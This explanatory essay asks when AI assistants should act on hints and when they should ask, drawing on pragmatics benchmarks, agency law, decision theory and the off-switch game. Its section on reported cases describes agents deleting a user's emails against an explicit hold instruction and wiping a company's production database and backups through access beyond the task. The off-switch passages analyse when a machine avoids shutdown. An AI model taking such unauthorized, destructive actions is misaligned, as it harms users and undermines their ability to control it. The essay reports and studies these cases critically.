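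Whereas people did the interpreting in the robot study, *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do it. Twelve models, mostly versions from early 2024, and 52 Koreans aged 20 to 30 answered the same 240 multiple-choice questions. Each question describes a situation and a remark, then asks what the speaker is doing by making the remark.

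The items come in pairs that use the same words. In one item, a husband says "It's nice outside" because his wife has asked about the weather. In the other, the wife sees him lying on the couch and says it to suggest that they go out. This design is good because a model that always looks for a hidden meaning, or never does, will get one item in each pair wrong.

People chose the expected answer 78 percent of the time. The best models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, chose it 72 and 71 percent of the time. The weakest, Claude 3 Haiku, chose it 34 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

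Statements used as directives were the hardest kind of indirect remark for people and for every model except the small Llama 3. On these items, people scored 72 percent and Claude 3 Opus scored 63 percent. The figures printed for GPT-4 are identical to those for Mistral-small and don't match GPT-4's average elsewhere in the paper, so they are probably a copying mistake. The other ten models averaged about 25 percent, no better than guessing.

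Koo and colleagues attribute the low scores to reliance on literal meaning. If a statement makes sense as information, the models tend not to look for a further meaning. The paired items support this explanation. The models other than Claude 3 Opus scored, on average, about 32 percentage points higher when the speaker meant the words literally than when the speaker meant something more. But reliance on literal meaning can't be the whole explanation, because people also found directives hardest, and they had no general habit of taking remarks literally. Overall, they did slightly better on indirect remarks than on direct ones.

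Unlike the other models, Claude 3 Opus did better on indirect items than on direct ones, getting 75 percent of the indirect items right and 69 percent of the direct ones. Several models with much lower indirect scores got more than 80 percent of the direct items right. Some of Opus's mistakes on direct items were presumably choices of an unrelated option, so we can't attribute all of them to seeing hints that weren't there.

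Newer models do better on the visual benchmark by Kim and colleagues, though its items are different, so the scores aren't directly comparable. It has 45 English and 57 Korean items, each with a picture, an indirect request and four possible interpretations. As a check, the researchers retested most of the models with the pictures shuffled, so that each request came with an unrelated scene. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

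| Model | English | English, wrong picture | Korean | Korean, wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 93 | 80 | 88 | 81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82 | 73 | 78 | 65 |
| HyperCLOVA | 78 | – | 79 | – |
| Qwen3 | 76 | 69 | 52 | 50 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 76 | 64 | 49 | 42 |
| A.X-4.0-VL-Light | 76 | 71 | 52 | 48 |
| LLaVA | 51 | 47 | 25 | 27 |
| KoLLaVA | 29 | 29 | 33 | 31 |

The last five are small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 are no longer their makers' newest models, so current ones may score higher.

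Mild hints, which mention nothing related to the wanted action, remained the hardest. In English, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 together got 93 percent of the conventional requests right and all of the strong hints, but only 70 percent of the mild ones. In Korean the figures were 100, 86 and 75 percent. Each level has few items, so one or two awkward questions could shift these percentages noticeably.

Most of the errors were missed requests. The models often chose an answer that treated the remark as a description of the scene, even when the picture showed something like a cluttered room or a worried face. But the benchmark is much better at detecting missed requests than invented ones, because every item contains a request. A model that interpreted every remark as a request could still do well. The Korean pairs test for the two errors more fairly, and most models erred toward the literal meaning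 there too. These results are decent evidence about the models of early 2024 and weaker evidence about later ones.

### What a single right answer leaves out

The drop with shuffled pictures shows that the pictures help. Kim and colleagues also take it as evidence that the models need the picture to understand the request, but Gemini 3 still got 80 percent of the English items right with a picture of some other scene, so many of the answers must be fairly clear from the text. In one published example, a student asks to borrow a classmate's notes for an hour, and the correct option is that she wants to borrow the notes.

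For requests that really do depend on the picture, a careful hearer looking at the wrong one should become less sure. The benchmark can't register this, because it scores only the option the model chooses. The paper writes the choice as

A = argmax P(c | I, U)

where c is one of the four options, I the image and U the utterance. "Argmax" means that the model picks whichever option it considers most probable. All the other probabilities drop out of the score.

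Suppose the full-disk message were a multiple-choice question with deletion as the official answer. A model that gave deletion a 52 percent chance would choose it and get full marks, as would a model that gave it 99 percent. A model that replied "Do you want them deleted or moved?" would get no marks, because asking isn't one of the options. Even a model that could barely separate the four readings would score higher by guessing than by asking. The options also list the possible readings, whereas an assistant has to come up with them itself, including the possibility that the user wants the backups moved.

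This scoring works well enough if each remark has one clear meaning in its situation. Both groups of researchers tried to write such items, and Kim and colleagues checked by hand that the answer options were mutually exclusive. But a test made only of clear remarks leaves out the cases in which a hearer ought to ask, and if some remarks are still ambiguous, the scoring marks reasonable answers as wrong.

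One Korean test item seems to be flawed. A restaurant employee tells people waiting outside "It's sold out", and the official answer is that the employee is suggesting they go somewhere else. All 52 people and all 12 models answered that the employee was giving information. Koo and colleagues treat this as a failure to recognise a directive, but when 52 native speakers agree on an answer, it is more likely that the official one is wrong or that the description leaves out too much. On another item, someone points at an air conditioner and says "It's too cold", and 51 of the 52 people recognised a request. The two items count equally toward the score, so part of the human error rate may be disagreement with the official answers.

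The spread of people's answers would be a better guide to whether a message is ambiguous. An assistant rarely needs to ask about a remark that 51 of 52 people understand in the same way, but it has good reason to consider asking about one that splits them evenly. As with the restaurants, a split can mean either that everyone is unsure or that two groups confidently disagree. In either case, a hearer who is certain of one reading is overconfident.

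The researchers also ran the Korean test three times on each model and averaged the scores, because a model's answers can vary between runs. That variation indicates some uncertainty, which the average hides. Stable answers would be less informative, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

Four of the models also explained the speaker's intention in their own words, and human raters graded the explanations, giving partial credit. GPT-3.5 scored 79 out of 100, compared with 50 percent on multiple choice. Claude 3 Opus scored 90 in the results table, but 65 in the paper's abstract. Opus often listed several possible intentions, which it couldn't do on multiple choice. The raters judged how well it understood the remark, so a high mark doesn't show whether it would have asked the speaker which intention was right.

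## How an assistant reads too much into a request

An assistant can guess correctly what a user would like and still be wrong to do it. Multiple-choice tests of indirect requests measure only whether the guess is correct. An assistant can over-interpret a request by misjudging its force, content or scope.

### Three errors and how to spot them

An assistant makes a *force error* when it takes a question or remark as an order. It makes a *content error* when it sees that the user wants something done but does the wrong thing. It makes a *scope error* when it does what the user asked and then does more. The messages in this table are invented.

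| Error | To a coding assistant | What it does | To a calendar assistant | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | "Why does the login test still use the old database?" | Switches the test to the new database | "Is Thursday's meeting with Priya still on?" | Emails Priya to confirm |
| Content | "Do something about the login test." | Deletes the test | "Sort out the clash on Thursday." | Cancels the meeting the user wanted to keep |
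| Scope | "Fix the login test." | Fixes it, rewrites the tests beside it and upgrades a library | "Move Thursday's meeting with Priya to Friday." | Moves it, then declines two other invitations for Friday |

A reviewer can find a force error in a transcript by locating the first action that changed something and checking whether a directive came before it. An unanswered question is another sign. For example, a programmer asks why a test uses the old database, and the assistant changes the test without answering.

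In a content error, the user gives a directive, but the assistant's summary describes an action the user never named. For example, the user asks the assistant to "do something about" a failing test, and the assistant writes in its summary that it "removed" the test. This can look like success because a deleted test no longer fails.

Loose requests make scope errors likely. One of the developers' examples is "clean up my desktop". The errors show up in the list of files, recipients or dates that the assistant touched, and the assistant often introduces them with the word "also" in its summary.

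A request can require actions the user didn't mention, as fixing a test requires opening it, so an unmentioned action isn't automatically an error. Whether an action is overreach also depends on more than its type. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The researchers counted 11 of the agent's 18 actions as required by the day's stated goals and 7 as overreach. Both groups included spending money, sending messages and deleting things, so a blanket rule about sending or deleting would have misclassified some actions.

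The overreach included actions, such as calling the airport when the task didn't include a call, and access to data, such as reading the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. A reviewer who looks only for changes will miss the bank example, because reading data changes nothing.

An assistant can also read too little into a request. *Autistic and non-autistic adults use discourse context to determine a speaker's intention* gives the example of a listener who answers "Isn't it cold in here?" with "Yes, it is" and leaves the heater off. A coding assistant does the same if a user writes "the login test is failing again" and it only agrees. The user then has to ask again, as people did with the literal-minded robot. A user who has gone home can't ask again, and may find in the morning that the disk filled up overnight. An assistant can also read the scope too narrowly, for instance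 by asking permission to open the file it was told to fix. Simply training an assistant to do less would therefore replace over-interpretation with under-interpretation.

### Why understanding a hint may not be enough

Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The logic of indirect speech*, argue that people hint partly so that they can later claim to have meant nothing by it. Their main example is a driver who has run a red light and is thinking of bribing the police officer. Openly offering a bribe to an honest officer leads to an arrest. If the driver instead says something like "maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here", a corrupt officer can accept, while an honest one can't prove it was a bribe and just writes the ticket.

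Let q be the share of officers who are honest, and let c₀, c₁ and c₂ be the costs of the bribe, the ticket and an arrest, from smallest to largest. The driver's expected cost is:

- c₁ for saying nothing
- q·c₁ + (1 − q)·c₀ for a hint that only a corrupt officer will act on
- q·c₂ + (1 − q)·c₀ for an open offer

Suppose a bribe costs a driver $50, a ticket $200 and an arrest $5,000, and half the officers are honest. On average, the driver loses $200 by keeping quiet, $125 by hinting at a bribe and $2,525 by offering one openly. Hinting is the cheapest choice as long as some officers are honest and some are not.

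This doesn't show that an assistant should always wait. The driver would be glad for a corrupt officer to act on the hint at once, and needs protection only from a hostile reaction. Lee and Pinker's *Rationales for Indirect Speech* also connects deniability with speakers who don't know whether the hearer is cooperative or antagonistic. Few users worry that their assistant will become hostile because they want some backups deleted.

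Other parts of the theory apply better to assistants. Pinker and colleagues hold that someone who gives a plain command presumes a right to give orders, so people soften their commands to protect the relationship. A user who hints for this reason probably does want the assistant to act.

But a hint also lets both people avoid acknowledging what was meant. In another of their examples, Harry invites Sally up to see his etchings and she declines. Both know what he meant, but neither can be sure that the other knows they know, so they can carry on as friends, which they couldn't do after an open proposition. Pinker and colleagues conclude that the deniability has to be possible but doesn't have to be plausible.

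The user with the full disk has a similar freedom. If the assistant asks about the backups, the user can still say "I was only complaining" or "not the March one", or decide to buy a bigger disk. These answers come too late if the assistant has already deleted the backups. The loss is most serious when the user hadn't made up their mind, which Clark thought was sometimes true of people who hint. Polite users and undecided users may type the same words, so the assistant can't tell from the hint alone which kind of user wrote it.

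Pinker and colleagues present a theory and its predictions but do not test them. Gotzner and Scontras (2026), in *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals*, provide some experimental support for deniability, but they studied how people interpret phrases such as "not happy" from a speaker who habitually uses loopholes, not how people interpret requests.

The killing of Archbishop Thomas Becket in December 1170 is a famous example of a hint taken as an order. According to tradition, Henry II of England, furious with Becket, cried out "Will no one rid me of this turbulent priest?" Four of his knights then crossed the Channel and killed Becket in Canterbury Cathedral. The wording of Henry's outburst is a later version, and the early accounts differ. But the traditional words are a question, and even as an order they could have meant arrest or exile. Henry denied that he had wanted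 Becket dead, and though the knights may have guessed his wishes correctly, he hadn't ordered the killing.

### What agency law lets an agent infer

The law of agency sets out what people may assume when they act for an absent employer on incomplete instructions. In law, an *agent* is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the *principal*, under that person's control. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, published by the American Law Institute, summarizes the American rules, and courts often cite it. Its definition of agency requires two persons who both consent, so it applies to an AI assistant only by analogy.

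Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has *actual authority* to take an action if the agent reasonably believes, in accordance with the principal's *manifestations*, that the principal wants it taken. Manifestations are the words and conduct by which the principal expresses a wish. A good guess based on anything else does not give the agent authority. Open Casebook, a collection of free law textbooks, imagines an assistant who buys the boss a $5 coffee because of a magazine article and has the seller bill the boss. The assistant probably had no authority, because the idea came from the article and not from anything the boss expressed. Perrault and Allen's helpful clerk, who fetches steaks that the customer only asked about, is in a similar position.

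Section 2.02 deals with how far authority extends. Open Casebook's *Agency* reproduces its three parts, which in plainer words are:

1. The agent may do what the principal's manifestations designate or imply, and also whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act.
2. If the agent knows what the principal means by certain words, that meaning counts. Otherwise the agent should read them as a reasonable person in the same position would, considering the context and the agent's duty to the principal.
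3. The agent's view of the principal's objectives must fit those manifestations and what a reasonable person would infer from the circumstances in which the agency arose.

An agent hired to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, but not a games console. *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency* gives a closer case, in which a hotel manager may reorder stationery but may not rename the hotel and commission a new logo.

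These rules lead to the same conclusions about the full-disk message as the earlier analysis. If the assistant has a record of what the user chose in the spring, it can reasonably interpret the message as a request to move the backups again. If it has no record, the message doesn't clearly imply deletion, and freeing up space doesn't require it. But checking how big the backups are is incidental to almost anything the user might want.

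Comment h to section 2.02 concerns discretion that seems broad enough to cover a drastic act. It lists three kinds of act that should make a reasonable agent doubt that the principal meant to authorize them: crimes and other legal wrongs, acts that cannot benefit the principal economically, and acts with significant legal consequences separate from the transaction the principal directed. For the third kind, the agent should consider whether someone in the principal's position would likely have anticipated the act.

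In *Ping v. Beverly Enterprises, Inc.*, Abramson (2012) applied this comment for the Supreme Court of Kentucky. Alma Duncan had signed a power of attorney that allowed her daughter to do "any, all, and every act" necessary on her behalf, and had asked for it to be read liberally. When Duncan entered a nursing home after a stroke, her daughter signed a stack of papers without reading them. One was an optional agreement that sent any dispute to private arbitration. After Duncan died, the home tried to use the agreement to keep her estate's negligence claim out of court.

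The court held that the daughter had no authority to sign the arbitration agreement. The document she was acting under dealt mainly with money, property and medical care, and its sweeping phrases covered only what those matters required. Abramson noted that other courts had allowed such signatures when the patient couldn't be admitted without agreeing to arbitration. Courts disagree about optional agreements, though, and one in New Mexico had upheld one.

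An instruction to a coding assistant to "do whatever it takes to get the build working" resembles Duncan's power of attorney. It covers drastic steps that the build needs, but not wiping a database if changing a setting would also work. The analogy is loose because comment h is about legal consequences, whereas deleted data is mostly a practical loss. But comment h's test of what the principal would have anticipated applies to both.

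Comment h, as Abramson quotes it, calls for the agent to consider what the principal would expect, but doesn't explicitly require the agent to ask. The rule for emergencies comes closer to requiring it. According to *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency*, an agent who can't practicably reach the principal may do what is reasonably necessary to prevent a substantial loss, even if the act would normally need specific permission. An assistant can't rely on that rule if the user can answer a message.

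### What happened in reported cases

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, had an AI agent called OpenClaw go through her email. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent trashed or archived hundreds of messages and carried on when she told it to stop. She had to run to her computer and kill the processes.

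The agent carried out what it was only supposed to suggest, but Yue didn't think it had misread her. Her explanation was that the inbox was so large that the software had to compress its record of the conversation, and her instruction disappeared in the process. She also told Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*

She told an X user, in a quoted exchange, that she had beforehand deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find and might have missed one. Her diagnosis may be right, but nobody else seems to have confirmed it.

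A clearer scope error occurred at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in April 2026 that he had given a routine task to a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Blaze Media's *Rogue AI's sudden disobedience wipes companies' data*, the agent ran into mismatched credentials, found a token that gave far more access than the company realized, and deleted the production database and its volume-level backups. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that the deletion took nine seconds.

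When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment, and that "you never asked me to delete anything". A model's explanation after the fact is poor evidence of what caused its behavior, and the story comes largely from Crane's posts. But the reply is consistent with his account on the main point, that the task didn't include a deletion.

Blaze Media also describes a case closer to an elliptical request. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online community DataTalks.Club, was moving a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when he noticed that a configuration file was missing. He uploaded it, expecting the agent to use it to repair the process. The agent instead deleted everything the file was meant to track. If that account is accurate, the agent made a content error, because Grigorev did want it to do something with the file,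 but he wanted a repair rather than a deletion.

The closest example of an agent treating a question as permission to act is an incident at Meta. Mint's *Could your AI agent blackmail you* (2026) reports that an agent received a technical question and posted its answer to an entire internal forum without permission. The advice was flawed, and a security crisis followed. Mint's piece is an opinion column, so the details deserve some caution.

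Some deletions don't come from misreading a request. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that a professor lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. The request to renumber pages was clear, and the agent blamed its own carelessness, so a question about what the professor wanted would probably not have helped.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overstep on harmless coding tasks, which news stories can't show because uneventful runs go unreported. It counted actions such as deleting unrelated files or wiping an old credentials backup. Claude Code never overstepped when the scenarios included a passage stating what it was authorized to do, but did so in 17.1 percent of the same scenarios when that passage was removed. The reported significance level implies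 that only a dozen or so scenarios changed, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the other models in the comparison showed increases of a similar size.

Most users never write such a passage, so the higher figure is probably closer to everyday use. Tests that score only task completion won't reveal the problem because, as *SNARE* (2026) notes, they count a run as a success even if it had out-of-scope side effects.

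### Don't human assistants act on hints all day?

Human assistants act on requests that were never stated, and people value them for it. When an executive sighs "I'm exhausted" and the assistant moves the five o'clock call to the morning, nobody complains of overreach. It may seem unfair to hold software to a stricter standard.

But the executive's assistant has more evidence than the sigh. They have worked together for years, and the executive has thanked the assistant for moving some calls and complained about others. In the terms of section 2.02, the assistant knows what this principal means by those words. A temp who heard the same sigh on their first day would leave the call alone or ask.

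An AI assistant may have no such history, or may lose it in the middle of a job, as Yue believes hers did. A human assistant who had heard "don't do anything until I tell you" would be unlikely to forget it because the inbox was large. Yue had also become overconfident about using the instruction on her real inbox because it had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

People also have more reason to check first, because they face consequences for their mistakes. Someone who threw away hundreds of the boss's emails would have to face the boss and might lose their job. OpenClaw's agent apologized, saved a new rule to its memory file and promised not to do it again, but it had just broken the previous rule, so the promise gives little assurance. Yue was left to deal with the inbox. Agents can also do damage faster. A person deleting a company's records by hand would usually take long enough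 for someone to notice, but the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

Developers can narrow some of these gaps. An assistant with a reliable record that a user always has old backups moved to the same drive has much the same grounds for moving them as a human colleague would. But a good human assistant who reschedules calls because their employer sighed wouldn't shred the contents of a filing cabinet for the same reason. The comparison with human assistants supports acting on hints when the task is familiar and easy to undo, but offers much less support for deleting the only copy of something because the user sounded annoyed with it.

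## Deciding whether to ask or act

Decision theory can be used to calculate how sure an assistant needs to be before it acts on a hint, given estimates of how likely each reading is and how bad each mistake would be.

### The value of asking

Let P(r) be the probability of reading r, and let L(a, r) be the loss if the assistant takes action a when the user meant r. Let c be the cost of asking, which covers the interruption, the time the user spends answering and any delay. Then

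value of asking = minₐ Σᵣ P(r) L(a, r) − Σᵣ P(r) minₐ L(a, r) − c

The first term is the lowest expected loss if the assistant acts now and has to choose one action for all the readings. The second is the expected loss if it could learn the reading first and then choose the best action for that reading. The assistant should ask when the value is positive.

Decision theorists call the difference between the first two terms the *expected value of perfect information*. Real answers often leave some uncertainty about what the user meant. If the assistant asks "Shall I delete the old backups?" and the user says no, three of the four readings remain. The formula therefore gives the most that a question could be worth, and how close a real question comes to that maximum depends partly on its wording.

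A simpler version covers many cases. Suppose that one reading leads with probability p, that acting correctly costs nothing, and that every mistake costs the same amount L. Acting on the leading reading then has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, and knowing the reading would reduce this to zero. Asking is worthwhile if (1 − p)L is greater than c, so the assistant should act without asking only when

p > 1 − c/L

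### The backups in minutes

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the user with the full disk wants the old backups deleted. That is higher than the 52 percent calculated earlier, perhaps because this user has deleted old backups before. For illustration, suppose also that answering a question takes the user 1 minute. If the assistant permanently deletes backups the user wanted to keep, redoing the lost work takes 600 minutes. If it moves them to a recoverable bin instead, restoring them takes 5. The bin has to be on another drive, since files in a bin on the same disk usually keep taking up space until someone empties it.

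| Action | Cost of a mistake | Cost of asking | Expected cost of acting | Act only if p is above | At p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete permanently | 600 | 1 | 180 | 0.998 | Ask |
| Move to the bin | 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | Ask |
| Delete permanently, user away | 600 | 60 | 180 | 0.9 | Wait |
| Move to the bin, user away | 5 | 60 | 1.5 | Any value | Act |

The assistant should ask before permanently deleting files unless it would be right at least 599 times in 600. It should also ask before moving files to the bin, but asking then saves only half a minute on average. If the user took two minutes to answer, they would be better off if the assistant just moved the files.

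In the last two rows, the user has gone home and a job will fail overnight if the disk fills up, so waiting for an answer loses 60 minutes. The assistant should still wait before deleting the files permanently, because the expected loss from deleting them is 180 minutes. It should move the files to the bin without asking. If that turned out to be wrong, the loss would be 5 minutes, which is less than the loss from waiting, so the assistant doesn't need to be confident at all. The emergency rule in agency law supports the same conclusion.

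The simple version compares only asking and acting, but the assistant can also leave the backups alone. With the user at the keyboard, suppose leaving them alone loses 10 minutes if the user wanted them deleted, because the user has to notice and write again. The expected loss is 7 minutes, far below the 180 for permanent deletion. If leaving and deleting them are the only alternatives to asking, the value of asking under the full formula is 7 − 1 = 6 minutes, not 179. The assistant should still ask, but if a question took 8 minutes, it should leave the backups alone without asking.

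### When a question isn't worth asking

A question is useless if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the answer. More precisely, *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states that a question can't have positive information value if the answer doesn't change what the assistant believes, what it has authority to do, or how good its later actions would be. For example, an assistant that would measure the backups however it interpreted the request gains nothing by asking whether the user would like to know their size first.

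Sometimes one easy action works for every reading of a request. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. With four drinks on offer, participants were more likely to list them all when they didn't know the customer's taste, but no more likely to ask about it. With eight drinks, which took more work to list, they were more likely to ask when they didn't know. The restaurants that listed all their cards for Clark's caller were also giving an answer that worked for either reading.

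The table also shows that making an action reversible can matter more than being more certain what the user meant. If the assistant raised its confidence from 0.7 to 0.95, the expected loss from permanent deletion would fall from 180 minutes to 30. Using the bin instead reduces the expected loss to 1.5 minutes, even at 0.7 confidence.

Another advantage of reversible actions is that the assistant can learn from the user's reaction to them. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that uses this. A language model proposes several readings of a request and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then scores possible actions against each reading, and simulates both the user's answer to a question and, where the user can correct a finished action, the likely correction. The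 assistant asks only if asking scores higher than acting after subtracting a penalty for asking.

On a set of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the user's preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as the benchmark's own model, which was fine-tuned to ask questions and satisfied 44 percent. In a question-answering task where users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often estimated that asking first had no advantage. That is right if corrections are easy, but language models simulated the users in these tests, so the results don't show how many corrections a real person would put up with.

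A read-only first step can also make the question unnecessary. Before asking about the backups, the assistant can list their dates and sizes. If they take up only 2 percent of the disk, deleting them won't solve the problem, and the assistant can look for what will. It can also check for a record of what the user did the last time the disk filled up. These checks should stay within the task, because reading unrelated data can also be overreach.

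Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, work out when such a search should stop. Let h be the chance that the records contain the answer, and s the chance that one search finds it if they do. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

h·s(1 − s)ᵏ / (1 − h + h(1 − s)ᵏ)

If h is 0.5 and s is 0.6, the first search has a 30 percent chance of success, the second 17 percent and the third 8 percent. Each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there, so at some point the assistant should ask. In the model, an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because the person can answer while the work continues. It can also keep searching after asking, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The model assumes that a successful search always gives the right answer, which is optimistic for preferences. A record that the user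 moved the backups to another drive in the spring is good evidence of what the user wants now, but that drive may also have filled up since.

### Thresholds for doing nothing, asking and acting

The idea of using expected utility to choose between asking and acting is older than language models. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming email and helped users schedule appointments. A classifier, trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something after reading a message. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with its best guess filled in.

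Horvitz compares the expected utility of doing nothing, asking, and acting as the probability that the user wants the service rises. Acting is best when the user wants the service and worst when the user doesn't. Asking usually falls in between in both cases, because an unwanted question is less annoying than an unwanted action, and a needless question before a wanted action wastes a little time. Asking is therefore the best choice over some middle range of probabilities. Below that range the assistant should do nothing, and above it the assistant should act.

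As before, a user at the keyboard loses 10 minutes if the assistant wrongly leaves the backups alone and 1 minute if it asks. These figures give the following thresholds.

| Action considered | Leave alone | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete permanently | p below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.998 | p above 0.998 |
| Move to the bin | p below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.8 | p above 0.8 |

The lower threshold is the same in both rows because it depends only on how bad it is to miss a request. Below it, the remark is so likely to be just a complaint that even a one-minute question isn't worth the user's time. If the assistant couldn't ask, each action would have a single threshold, 0.98 for permanent deletion and 0.33 for the bin. At p = 0.7, it should then use the bin but not delete permanently.

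Horvitz points out that the thresholds change with the situation. An unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so the assistant needs to be surer before acting. A user in a hurry loses more if the assistant fails to act, which lowers the threshold. LookOut let users set both thresholds, which is useful because the developer can't know how much a particular person dislikes interruptions.

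He also recommends doing less but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the relevant week and let the user choose. An assistant that is unsure about the backups can similarly report on them. LookOut could act on moderate probabilities because a wrong guess only left the user with an unwanted calendar window to close.

### Why a machine might have reason to defer

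*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses similar reasoning to explain why a machine would let a person stop it. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U, which may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off, which has a value of zero, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human can allow the action or switch the robot off.

If the human allows the action exactly when U is positive, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average value once the human has blocked all the harmful cases. On its own, the robot can expect at most max(E[U], 0), because it has to decide before it learns whether U is positive. Waiting is therefore never worth less than deciding alone, and it is worth more whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

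Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to move the backups to the bin. With probability 0.7 the user wants them gone, and moving them saves 10 minutes. Otherwise, moving them loses 5 minutes. Acting at once saves 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 minutes on average, while waiting for permission saves 0.7 × 10 = 7. The difference of 1.5 minutes equals the expected loss from acting in the earlier table. Announcing an action and waiting for approval is a way of asking permission, and the game assumes it takes no time. A real question takes 1 minute, which reduces the advantage of asking to half a minute, as before.

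The robot's reason to wait comes from its uncertainty about what the human wants. A robot that was sure of U would learn nothing from her decision. The argument also makes several other assumptions:

- The robot's only goal is the human's utility.
- The human is at least roughly rational and chooses in line with her own preferences.
- The game happens once, and waiting costs nothing.
- Her decision is the robot's only source of information about U.

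The assumption about rationality does much of the work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also consider a human who makes occasional mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

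Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, π′ is how quickly that probability rises with U, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and the human's decision depends on how good the action is for her, and less when it is confident and she often overrules it for no good reason.

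*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that deferring to a human who sometimes errs is never the best choice for a machine that is certain of its estimate. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a machine that is too uncertain waits so often that it is of little use.

Suppose the user sometimes clicks "yes" without reading and approves one in ten unwanted deletions this way. The expected loss from asking about permanent deletion is then 0.3 × 0.1 × 600 = 18 minutes, plus 1 minute for the question. That is far better than deleting without asking, but worse than the 7 minutes for leaving the backups alone. Asking to move the backups to the bin takes only 1.15 minutes in total, so it remains the better proposal even for a careless user.

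The human may also lack information that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a machine assisting a perfectly rational human can then sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown. Letting the machine share a limited amount of what it knows can make it defer less in some cases. This is a reason for an assistant to check what the backups contain before asking, so that the user isn't approving the deletion of something neither of them has looked at. It is also a reason not to rely on uncertainty alone to keep a machine under human control. The theorem is about an ideal agent that maximizes a person's utility, and a language model that has learned to complete tasks may not be one.

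### Estimating how likely a reading is

An assistant has to estimate p for all of these calculations. One way is to have the model interpret the same message several times and count how often each reading comes up. If the model reads the message as "delete" in seven of ten samples, the estimate is 0.7. The assistant has to group the samples by meaning, because "remove the old backups" and "delete them" are the same reading.

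Ten samples give only a rough estimate, since seven out of ten is compatible with a true share from about 0.4 to 0.9. That may be enough to decide about the bin. For permanent deletion, the model would have to choose "delete" about 1,800 times in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that it does so more than 599 times in 600, and even then it could be consistently wrong.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) reviews the alternatives. Developers can use the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, but many commercial services don't reveal them. They can also train a separate program to predict when the model is wrong, but this requires labelled examples and sometimes access to the model's internal workings. The simplest option is to ask the model how sure it is. This takes no extra runs, though models tend to overstate their confidence.

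Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied the value-of-asking rule directly, using probabilities the model stated. The model assigned a probability to each possible intention, simulated answers to several questions, and asked the best one only if the expected gain outweighed the burden of asking. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It also asked more when a right answer was worth more.

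It did worse when the penalty for asking was high. In one comparison on the guessing and diagnosis tasks, it came first at the three lowest penalties per question but not at the two highest. At the highest penalty it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0, so it was still asking questions that lowered its score more than they helped. The stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less so for diagnosing diseases, where a correct answer was worth ten times as much.

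Low confidence can also have two causes. The user may not have said which files to delete, or the assistant may not know the right command. A clarifying question helps with the first problem but probably not with the second. Matsnev's method, published in June 2026, has the model report two numbers at each step. *Request uncertainty* runs from 0, when the user has specified everything that matters, to 1, when critical details are missing. *Action confidence* is how likely the model thinks its next action is to make progress. The model reports request uncertainty before choosing an action, and it must ask if that number is 0.5 or more.

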